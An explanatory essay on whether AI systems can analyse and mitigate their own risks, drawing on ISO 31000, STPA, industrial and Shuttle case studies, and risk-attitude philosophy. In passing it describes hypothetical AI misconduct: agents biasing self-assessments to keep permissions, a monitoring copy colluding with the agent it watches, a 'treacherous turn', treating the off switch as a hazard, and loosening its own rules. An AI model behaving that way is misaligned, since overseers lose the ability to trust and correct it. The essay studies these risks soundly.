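# Can advanced AI systems analyse and mitigate the risks of their own operation?

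## What risk analysis and mitigation involve, and what changes when an AI studies itself

Risk analysis means finding out how an activity could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. Mitigation means acting to make that result less likely or less severe. Airlines, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power stations routinely do both, and ordinary workplaces do them in a simpler form.

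General-purpose AI now needs the same work. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can write, reason and produce computer code. Some AI systems only answer questions, while others, called agents, use tools to take actions such as running programs, changing files or placing orders. An agent can do damage, so somebody has to analyse its risks. The AI itself could do this, but whether it is well suited to the work depends on what the work involves.

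### The steps that people follow

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives a general account of the routine in *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which applies to any type of risk in any industry. A third edition, listed as a committee draft on ISO's *Risk management* page, will replace it. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the everyday meaning, since the effect can be good as well as bad, and it means that something is a risk only in relation to someone's objectives. For the dangers of AI, it is more useful to define risk more narrowly as the possible losses, together with how likely and how severe they are. This is close to a definition that *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives alongside ISO's.

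A puddle on a supermarket floor can illustrate the steps of risk analysis. The manager first decides what counts as a loss, meaning an outcome that the people affected want to avoid. Here the obvious loss is a customer's broken hip. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) hold that a system's stakeholders, such as management, regulators or customers, must name the losses before any analysis begins, rather than leaving the analyst to invent them.

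The manager also needs a risk criterion, the rule for how much risk is acceptable. ISO says the criterion should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and obligations, and take account of stakeholders' views. In *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the rule is to do whatever is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble a safeguard would take. A supermarket, for example, need not close whenever it rains, but it does have to keep a mop to dry wet floors.

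The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. In an example from IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for workplace safety, a leaking freezer is the cause, the wet floor is the hazard, and a broken hip is the loss. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers can control the hazard but often not the rest of the path to the loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearest city.

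The manager then estimates likelihood and severity. ISO allows estimates in words as well as numbers, and IOSH rates the wet floor, with warning signs already out, as a moderate risk. Rare and severe events are much harder to estimate. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft whose manufacturer had estimated that a cell in its lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

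The manager then compares the estimate with the criterion. ISO gives five possible outcomes: do nothing more, keep the existing safeguards, study the risk further, consider new safeguards, or reconsider the objective. The last is easy to forget, and here it could mean deciding that the shop does not need a fountain by the entrance.

Mitigation covers any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a loss. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of driving, where a person can slow down, choose a less dangerous road or wear a seatbelt. The risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk, and ISO says decision-makers should know how large it is. ISO also warns that a safeguard may not work as intended or may introduce new risks.

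So somebody has to keep watching. If the freezer still leaks, the puddle will be back by evening and the manager will have to return to an earlier step. This is why ISO describes the whole process as iterative.

The last step is to have the work checked. ISO asks for validation at "appropriate levels of the organization" and makes oversight bodies responsible for supervising top management. AI needs a stricter kind of independent check, by a reviewer who did not do the analysis and does not share the analyst's likely errors or interests. A manager who wrote the assessment, and whose bonus depends on keeping the aisle open, should not be the one to approve it.

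### Three methods for finding hazards

The hazards in a refinery or on a railway are harder to see than a wet floor, and engineers have developed set methods for finding them.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works upwards from a system's components, listing the ways each can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives the example of a valve that jams shut because of dirt or corrosion and stops the flow of water.

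A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a process could deviate from its design. ASEMS's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes a team from several disciplines that records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation. The consultancy Primatech explains that the team finds deviations by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as flow or temperature in each part of the plant.

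System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to be prevented. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then considers how each command could create a hazard by being missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, stopped too soon or continued too long.

STPA is added to the older methods because some accidents involve no broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal. The software treated it as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Such false signals were expected from the sensors, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file resembles this accident more than it resembles a jammed valve, because nothing in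 the agent has worn out.

### What counts as the AI's own operation

An AI's "own operation" can mean a single action during a task, a whole deployment, or the making of its next version. The risk analysis is quite different in each case.

An agent about to run a command may have only seconds to decide, using the information it has gathered so far. A single file deletion doesn't get a review by a HAZOP team, so the agent reduces risk analysis to a quick judgement about whether to go ahead, look further, ask a person or stop.

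A deployment is the AI together with the people, permissions and software around it, and an AI that studied only its own outputs would miss failures in the rest of the deployment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI company that uses an agent to run research experiments. The agent has access to the company's code and to the web, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The analysis covers the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The main hazard, one of 18, is that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders, but several of the unsafe commands belong to other parts of the system. For example, staff delay shutting the agent down after it has tried to send data out, a memory reset fails and information survives from one task to the next, or a human audit judges a malicious piece of work trustworthy.

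Mylius also describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius argues for a systematic method partly because language models could then do more of the analysis and leave less of it to human experts. According to Mylius, the published safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. An AI that followed ISO's steps carefully might therefore be more systematic than the companies' current practice.

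Making the next version is the least familiar of the three. An AI can write training code for its successor, prepare data or grade tests. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies trying to build human-level AI assess risks before training a model as well as before deploying it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% at least somewhat agreed with assessment before training, and 98% with assessment before deployment. An AI that carried out the assessment before training would be predicting the behaviour of a system that does not yet exist. The successor is a different system, but it belongs here because the present AI's work helps to shape it, and because two models from one developer, with similar data and training methods, may make the same errors.

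### When the analyst is also the system

In ordinary risk analysis, the analyst is separate from the plant being analysed. If an engineer wrongly believes that a valve is sound, the belief does not affect the valve's condition. This separation is missing when an AI system assesses itself, because the analyst is the system under study, a copy of it or a closely related model.

Thomas uses the term "process model" for a controller's picture of the thing it controls: what state that thing is in, what state it should be in and how it can change. Thomas counts a wrong process model among the major contributors to accidents, and the Mars lander's software had one. An agent can use the same process model both to choose an action and to assess its risk. If it has mistaken live data for rubbish, it will propose deleting the data and rate the deletion as harmless.

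Adding more copies of the same model may not improve a risk analysis much. According to ASEMS, ICI, the British chemical company that developed HAZOP in the early 1960s, had found that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. In HAZOP, people with different training follow a fixed procedure together. Copies of one model can follow the procedure, but they may all miss the same things. In Mylius's case, one of the monitors is a second instance of the agent that the company does not trust, and Mylius notes that it might collude with the first.

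An analyst's interests can also bias the analysis. When an AI assesses itself, the result may decide whether it finishes its task or keeps its permissions. Training that rewards finished tasks could be enough to bias the assessment, even if the AI doesn't want anything in a human sense.

Some of the changes favour the AI. A human committee meets before the plant opens and perhaps once a year afterwards, whereas an agent is present at every action. The agent also has a record of the steps that led to each action and can redo the analysis whenever something changes. ISO's iterative process calls for such updates, but people seldom have time to make them. Human analysts also overlook hazards and are often overconfident.

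Even if an AI can analyse its own risks, it may not act on the result. People sometimes bypass safety procedures they know. Before the Texas City explosion of 2005, the site had a safe standard procedure for releasing hydrocarbons through a venting system. Operators knew the procedure but instead released the hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air. Thomas reports that supervisors favoured this bypass because it shortened the start-up and had worked many times before.

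An agent could likewise write a sound essay on the dangers of deleting data and then delete the data. Another might behave cautiously but be unable to explain the hazards well. A written test measures only an agent's analysis, so assessing its conduct requires watching it work, ideally when it has a reason to take shortcuts.

### The storage example

This case and its figures are invented. An agent runs the order database of a company that supplies hospitals. The database is running out of room, and the agent must free some space tonight. It finds a volume, a separate section of storage, that looks like an old backup. It can delete the volume for free, or first copy the contents elsewhere for $400. If the volume holds the only copy of live orders, deleting it without copying it will cost $2 million. Of that, $10,000 comes out of the storage budget, which the agent was told to protect, and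 others pay the rest.

The loss is that orders vanish and hospitals go without supplies. The hazard is that the only copy of live orders sits on a volume that the agent treats as disposable. Copying the orders before deleting the volume is a mitigation, but some residual risk remains because the copy may be incomplete, or the agent may delete the original before the copying has finished.

Nobody has told the agent how likely it is that the volume is live, so it has to estimate. Nobody has given it a risk criterion either. Its narrow objective, "Protect the storage budget", does not settle how much risk to the hospitals' orders is acceptable.

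The case as described concerns one action, but the supplier could also ask about the deployment, including whether this agent should have permission to delete volumes at all. If the developer later trains a new model on records of the agent's work, a run of quick deletions that happened to turn out well could teach the new model that checking wastes money.

The strongest argument for having an AI analyse and mitigate its own risks is that it can go through every step of the routine each time it acts, with more technical knowledge than any one inspector, and that it only needs to match the fallible people who would otherwise do the work. The strongest objection is that whatever leads an AI to take a dangerous action can also lead it to judge that action safe, and that greater skill does not remove an error that the analyst and the system share.

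## The argument that a general AI could do this work, and the main objections

A general AI is a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, at their level or above. There is a simple argument that such a system could analyse and mitigate its own risks as well as people can:

1. Risk analysis is cognitive work. It consists of reading, imagining what could go wrong, estimating and comparing.
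2. A general AI does cognitive work at least as well as people do.
3. It can read its own logs and code, and it can consider more scenarios than a committee has time for.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid failure, because an agent that fails does not reach its goal.

Premises 1 to 3 are about ability and premise 4 is about motive. The argument needs both, since an AI that could do the analysis might have no reason to do it properly. The conclusion also compares AI with people, so it depends on how well people do the same work.

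### How well people do it

Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE had seven expert teams, including one from the British regulator HSE, analyse the risks of the same ammonia store. The store held up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one large tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the teams' results.

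All seven teams found the most important hazards, although their lists differed considerably in detail. Six of the teams also estimated how often each accident would happen, and these estimates differed much more. The highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest for some accidents. For example, one team expected the connection between a tanker truck and its unloading arm to break about once in 270 years, and another about once in 7 million years.

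The estimates of severity differed too. One team estimated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas could kill 1% of people at a distance of 570 metres, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. A town planner would draw very different safety zones from those two figures. The teams also disagreed on what a "catastrophic rupture" of the large tank meant. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid in, and one that part of the roof gave way.

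Some of this disagreement arose because the teams had made only one site visit and had assumed different pipe lengths and operating hours. When they all used the same figures, the spread for one 10-inch pipe fell from 20,000-fold to about sixfold. For the truck connection it was still 14,000-fold. One team had split that accident into four causes and had to guess the failure rates for three of them, because published rates existed for only one. Lauridsen and colleagues put the remaining spread for the other accidents at roughly 10-fold to 100-fold, but their table shows that the spread for a bursting truck tank grew from about 150-fold to 3,100-fold.

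Nobody knows the true frequencies, so the project measured how much the estimates disagreed rather than how wrong they were. Still, if two estimates differ 10,000-fold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their estimates, which suggests the teams were overconfident.

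The teams did better at ranking the accidents by likelihood. The six that estimated frequencies agreed on the least likely accident and largely agreed on the most likely. The seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would need, without considering how likely each failure was, and ranked the accidents differently.

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were just as far apart. The physicist Richard Feynman reported them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of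 main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent engineer 1 or 2 in 100.

Even the working engineers may have been too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used data from 30 years of flights to calculate what the risk had been at each stage of the Shuttle programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that this calculation put the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. They also estimate that, just before Challenger's last flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. The difference came mainly from dangers that analysts had missed or underrated.

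Benjamin and colleagues find a similar gap in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed analysis of its kind, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three have occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American reactors. But the study left out causes of two of the three accidents: inadequate control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and operators' errors at Chernobyl.

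So an AI could match human analysts and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Whether that is good enough depends on what the AI is allowed to do. An engineering team's mistake affects one plant, but a mistake built into a widely used model can recur wherever a copy is running.

### Testing the premises

Most risk analysis is cognitive work, and a software agent can do even the site visit largely by reading. But ISO's process includes choosing a risk criterion, and analytical skill does not give an analyst the right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Mitigation also requires permissions and resources. An agent may work out that it should copy a volume before deleting it, but it can't do so if it has nowhere to store the copy.

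A general AI, by definition, does cognitive work at least as well as people do, but only testing can show whether a particular system meets that definition. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, describe a test in which Collier and others asked ChatGPT and other language models to carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on products and suggest mitigations. Safety experts judged the results inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic, though possibly useful as a source of first ideas. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now, but they do show that fluent answers about engineering don't establish skill in risk analysis.

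Access to its own logs would give an AI a real advantage. In ASSURANCE, a few shared facts about a pipe removed most of the disagreement about it, and an agent starts with many such facts about its own work. But logs may record that the agent deleted a volume called "old_backup" without recording that the name was wrong. Access to its own code would help less than it might seem, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can predict what the model will do by reading those numbers, the way a programmer might by reading a short ordinary program.

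Considering more scenarios helps when the important ones are missing. It might have helped a great deal with the Shuttle and the reactors, but it would have added little at the ammonia plant, where every team had already identified the important scenarios. A more extensive search might have found the poor instruments at Three Mile Island, but it might also have listed them 6,000th among 10,000 possible failures. A person or program would still have to recognise which failures mattered.

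The premise about motive is the weakest. An agent has a reason to avoid whatever would stop it reaching its goal, but people may suffer losses that the goal does not cover. The storage agent from the earlier example can destroy the hospitals' orders and still complete its task, as long as it frees the space and stays within its budget. A goal can even conflict with safety measures. If being switched off would prevent an agent from finishing, the agent has a reason to treat the off switch as a hazard.

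Wanting to avoid failure doesn't guarantee a sound analysis either. NASA's managers had strong reasons not to lose a Shuttle, and they still believed, or at least claimed, that the chance of losing one was 1 in 100,000. Feynman also describes how NASA loosened its rules for approving flights. It first required sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time it was approving. Then some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and 1,375 seconds became the new limit, which left no margin. Feynman blames the launch schedule, since engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original rules in time. An AI agent with a deadline could loosen its own rules in the same way, with an equally reasonable-looking argument at each step.

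### Bradley's case against risk management

The parity argument assumes that the human routine works and concerns only whether an AI could follow it. A more radical objection is that the routine fails when the system under study is far more intelligent than people. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 peer-reviewed articles on the dangers of general AI, half of them philosophical discussions. In one of the few that examine risk management in detail, Bradley (2020) argues that ISO 31000 is not fit for dealing with a superintelligence, a system much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

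Bradley starts from ISO's requirement that a risk analyst identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and describe its consequences. If any of these is missing, the analyst has no basis for comparing the risk with a risk criterion or choosing safeguards.

Bradley argues that risk identification fails because nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Risk managers who face an unfamiliar problem usually begin with a standard list of threats and refine it. They might therefore prepare for an AI that breaks into a network, spreads and takes control of resources, as a human attacker would, but a superintelligence might do something quite different. People also tend to credit machines with human qualities such as empathy, even when they know better.

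The next step is to estimate likelihood, but there is no record to consult, as there is for asteroid strikes. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a nuclear accident that has never happened by breaking it into parts and combining the failure rates of the components, but only if they can say what the failure would be. For advanced AI they can't, so the consequences are unknown too. Bradley adds that one failure can set off others, which a method that follows each risk separately handles badly.

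Finally, the system may work against the safeguards. Bradley thinks a superintelligence could find out how people are managing the risk, as a professional criminal studies the locks, and act where they are not prepared. It might behave well until people released it and only then pursue its own aims, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Bradley therefore proposes watching for signs of a change in intent instead of relying on predictions of accidents. Sensors would track measures such as power use and processor load, a separate AI would look for anything abnormal, and a human would be able to intervene.

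Some of this counts more heavily against human analysts than against an AI. An AI might be less prone to overconfidence and to seeing machines as people, although a model trained on human writing could easily have picked up both habits. The lack of data is a problem for both, since neither can look up events that have not happened. But unlike the engineers at the ammonia plant, an AI can run copies of itself thousands of times in a simulation and see what they do. The results would be useful only if the copies behaved in the simulation as they would outside it.

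The possibility that the system works against its safeguards, however, is a strong reason not to rely on self-assessment. Much of Bradley's difficulty would disappear if the AI were honest, because it might know more about its own plans than any outsider. But asking a dishonest AI to assess itself would mean letting it choose the safeguards it intended to defeat. Bradley's proposal uses an AI as a monitor, but it must be a different AI, isolated from the one it watches and working alongside a human. The argument therefore still leaves room for AI as a risk analyst.

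Bradley also overstates how little people can foresee. Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied two established methods of analysis to an imagined general AI in charge of uncrewed combat aircraft. They identified five categories of risk, including poor performance, unsuitable goals and excessive control. Two of the five, involving the AI's goals and its superintelligence, were new to conventional safety management. Human analysts can therefore at least name hazards in a system that does not exist. However, the analysis does not provide their probabilities, and there is no way yet to check whether the list is complete.

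A more direct reply for present systems is that their operation produces data. An agent that manages files leaves a record of its commands, and its operator can count how often it deleted something it should have kept, or came close to doing so, without a theory of superintelligence. Bier and colleagues describe work by Madsen and others, who used US Coast Guard records from 2007 to 2022 to show that near misses can help predict accidents at sea. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, used the same basic approach for solid-fuel rockets, starting from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

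The reply is weaker for rare disasters and for systems that change quickly. McLean and colleagues point out that early safeguards may stop working as a general AI redesigns itself. Early statistics could become outdated for the same reason. Learning from accidents also requires accidents to happen, so it is useless for a loss from which people could not recover. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed the cause of each failure after it occurred. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably in its first 25 flights and fell substantially only after major events such as the loss of Challenger.

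People can also misread the data they have. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to the full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode, so the damage was a warning. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it got lucky with several deletions and took that as evidence that they were safe.

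### Three ways an AI's analysis could diverge

Even an AI that could carry out every step might produce a different analysis from the one the people affected would want, partly because of its priorities. Bier and colleagues report Paté-Cornell's concern that an AI's recommendations may not fit people's risk attitudes, meaning how much weight people give to bad outcomes beyond the outcomes' probability and size. The AI may also leave out losses that those people would count, as the storage agent would if it considered only the $10,000 that comes out of its budget.

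The AI's methods and assumptions could also differ, even if everyone agreed on the losses. The ASSURANCE teams studied the same plant but disagreed about what counted as a rupture, which failure data to use and whether to estimate frequencies at all. Such choices can reverse a decision. If the storage agent puts the chance that the volume is live at 1 in 1,000, deleting it without a copy has an expected cost of $2,000, so spending $400 on a copy is worthwhile. At 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $20 and copying looks wasteful. This 100-fold difference is within the range that remained between expert teams after they had agreed on the basic facts. ASSURANCE exposed these differences because its teams came from different organisations and worked in different ways. Seven copies of one model would lack that variety, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that their estimate was right.

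The third source of divergence is an interest in the result. During the Apollo programme, NASA paid General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the estimate was very low and strengthened NASA's preference for doing without numerical risk analysis. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, the agency stopped the analysis to avoid alarming the public. Feynman suggested that the managers who later gave a figure of 1 in 100,000 may have wanted to protect NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed it. If an AI's estimate of its own risk were too low, the figure alone would not show whether the cause was an honest mistake or an interest in keeping its permissions.

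## Deciding which losses count and how much risk is acceptable

An agent needs more than an accurate estimate of a risk to decide what to do. ISO defines risk in relation to objectives, so two analysts with different objectives can agree on every fact about a system and still recommend different things. A refinery's owner may worry most about lost production, while people living downwind may worry most about their lungs. An engineer can estimate how likely a leak is, but engineering can't determine how much production should be given up to protect a child from asthma.

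In the storage example, the agent's decision depends on which losses it counts, even when its calculations are correct. Suppose it investigates properly and correctly concludes that there is a 2% chance that the volume holds live orders. If it counts the full $2 million, deleting the volume without a copy has an expected loss of $40,000, so it spends $400 to copy the volume first. If it counts only the $10,000 that comes out of the storage budget, the expected loss is $200, half the price of the copy, so it deletes the volume without copying it.

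If a copy always works, an agent that counts every loss should make one whenever the chance of loss is above 0.02%, because 0.02% of $2 million is $400. An agent that counts just its budget should make one only when the chance is above 4%. Between these thresholds, which differ by a factor of 200, the two agents will act differently however good their estimates are.

The supplier could reduce the problem by telling the agent to count the hospitals' losses as well, but somebody would still have to decide what those losses are worth. The $2 million figure already puts a price on hospitals going without supplies, and a patient waiting for an operation might think it too low.

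### When the evidence is good enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements while establishing the facts, not only afterwards. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

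The storage agent faces inductive risk when it concludes that the volume is an old backup. A name and a date might be enough evidence if the volume could only contain temporary files, but not if it could contain a hospital's orders.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the choice with two tuberculosis tests, an example borrowed from the philosopher Elliott Sober. One test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick ones; the other wrongly flags 10% and misses 1%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, the first test would miss ten patients and wrongly flag nine healthy people, while the second would miss one and wrongly flag 90. Which test is better depends on whether missing nine more patients is worse than needlessly treating 81 more healthy people, and more laboratory work would not settle that.

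The standard reply to Rudner, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave in 1956, is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let somebody else decide what to do. This division of labour is attractive for an AI agent, which would report "2%" to a manager at the supplier, who knows what the orders are worth and has the authority to spend $400.

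Rudner had anticipated the reply and thought it only moved the problem, since an analyst who reports 2% has accepted that 2% is the right figure. The philosopher Heather Douglas later gave this argument more substance by looking at the choices scientists make before they have any result to report. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous, so regulators may restrict it needlessly, while leaving them out means regulators may protect people too little.

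The storage agent makes similar choices when it decides whether a file last opened 80 days ago is still in use, and whether to search one month of access records or twelve. A manager who receives only the 2% figure cannot see how the agent made those choices. Jeffrey's reply therefore works best when the agent reports its doubtful choices along with the probability, and a person has time to read them. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day cannot refer each one to a manager, so people have to tell it beforehand which mistakes are serious.

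### Whether a more intelligent system would choose better priorities

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something that a system pursues for its own sake. He called this the "orthogonality thesis". Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. If the thesis is right, a more intelligent storage agent would be better at finding out whether the volume was live, but it might still ignore harm to the hospitals and every other loss outside its budget.

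One objection is that this idea of intelligence is too narrow. People can think about their goals as well as how to reach them, and a system with all human abilities presumably could too. It might recognise that a storage budget matters only because of the business it serves. If there are moral truths, it might also discover that other people's losses matter and change its behaviour.

The objection shows that an intelligent system could revise its goals, but not that it would revise them in the direction people hope for. A system has to judge its goals by some standard, and that standard may be the goals it already has. It could also fully understand a moral argument without changing what it does, as some people do.

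The thesis is only about what is possible, though, not how likely it is. A language model has learned from human writing, and its developer has usually trained it to be considerate, so it may well count the hospitals' losses without being told to. But its skill at risk analysis would not be evidence that it does, so someone would have to check its priorities separately.

### How heavily to weigh a bad outcome

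An agent that counts every loss at full value still needs a risk attitude. The usual starting point is expected utility. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use two bets on a fair coin to show what this leaves out. In the first, heads wins 10 units of utility and tails loses 1. In the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so someone who cares only about expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Most people would take the first bet and refuse the second.

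Expected utility can explain some caution about money, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should treat that loss as more than 200 times as bad as losing $10,000. But expected utility does not explain all the caution people show, as the economist Maurice Allais found in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, because the other 89% chance gives the same result whichever option they pick. No set of utilities for the three amounts fits both preferences.

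The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such preferences. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which is the least that the person can get. It then adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

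Here p is the chance of the best outcome, and the function r describes the person's risk attitude. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p squared, good outcomes count for less and the person is risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this to a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300, or 50, so a risk-neutral person accepts. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, which lowers the value to −25, so the risk-averse person declines.

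Now suppose the storage agent counts the full $2 million but finds only a 0.015% chance that the volume is live. For simplicity, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. A risk-neutral agent expects to lose $300 by deleting without a copy, which is less than the $400 a copy costs, so it deletes. An agent that squares probabilities gives the 99.985% chance that nothing goes wrong a weight of about 99.97%. Deleting without a copy is then worth −$2,000,000 + 0.9997 × $2,000,000, or about −$600, so this agent copies first, even though it agrees with the risk-neutral agent about the losses and the probability.

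When a loss is rare, squaring has roughly the same effect as doubling its probability. It therefore changes the storage agent's decision only when the chance of loss is between about 0.01% and 0.02%, a much narrower range than the one in which it matters whose losses the agent counts. Caution also does not make up for ignoring other parties' losses. At a 2% chance, an agent that squares probabilities but counts only its own $10,000 loss values the gamble at −$396. A copy costs $400, so the agent deletes.

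Many philosophers and economists think that maximising expected utility is the only rational way to choose, partly because it does better in the long run. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would accept 100 of them, because the average gain is $125 per toss and 100 tosses are unlikely to lose money overall. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that AI agents could turn many one-off decisions into repeated ones, which would weaken the case for caution. If 10,000 storage agents each face the 0.015% gamble, copying every volume costs $4 million, compared with an average loss of $3 million if none are copied.

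That calculation assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all run on one model, so that an error in interpreting the supplier's volume names would affect every agent. There would then be a 99.985% chance that nothing happens and a 0.015% chance that all 10,000 volumes are live, at a cost of $20 billion. The average loss is still $3 million, so a risk-neutral decision-maker would be indifferent between the two situations, but most people would not be. A shared mistake of this kind is a realistic possibility for copies of one model.

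### Whose risk attitude an agent should have

People differ in how cautious they are, so someone has to decide whose level of caution an AI agent should adopt. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, compare two approaches. A "proxy" represents its user and takes risks as the user would. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer sets or at least limits the risk attitude, and users choose from the available options, much as savers choose between cautious and aggressive pension funds.

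The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. A financial adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild gamble and win. If the client values caution only as a way of ending up with enough money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also minds having the savings put at risk, the adviser has done something wrong even though the gamble paid off. The first view, on which a good result is what counts, suits the tool model, while the second suits the proxy model.

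Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools, mainly for two reasons. First, some users are reckless, and a developer should not build a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner would. Second, it is hard to measure a user's risk attitude well enough to copy it. Different methods disagree so much that they can rank the same people in different orders from cautious to bold.

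Buchak proposes that when an agent does not know what the people affected would want, it should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats a missed gain as less important than a loss, which is already a risk-averse assumption. An investor whose adviser has been too careful for 30 years, for instance, can reasonably complain about the missed gains.

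The objection is convincing when the user bears both the gains and the losses, as an investor does. It is weaker in the storage example, where the supplier saves $400 and the hospitals bear most of the loss. The argument for adopting the user's attitude to risk is weaker there too, because the storage manager is entitled to take risks with the storage budget but not with the hospitals' supplies. Buchak's rule would favour making the copy, at least until the hospitals had agreed to the risk. The rule still needs a definition of "reasonable", since an agent that copied every volume before every deletion would soon run out of space.

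Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise hold that developers have duties to outsiders as well as to users, and that limiting an agent's risk attitude is one way to meet those duties. They also warn that if a few companies supply most agents, those companies could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Letting developers set the risk attitude would make that problem worse.

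### Experiments on models' risk attitudes

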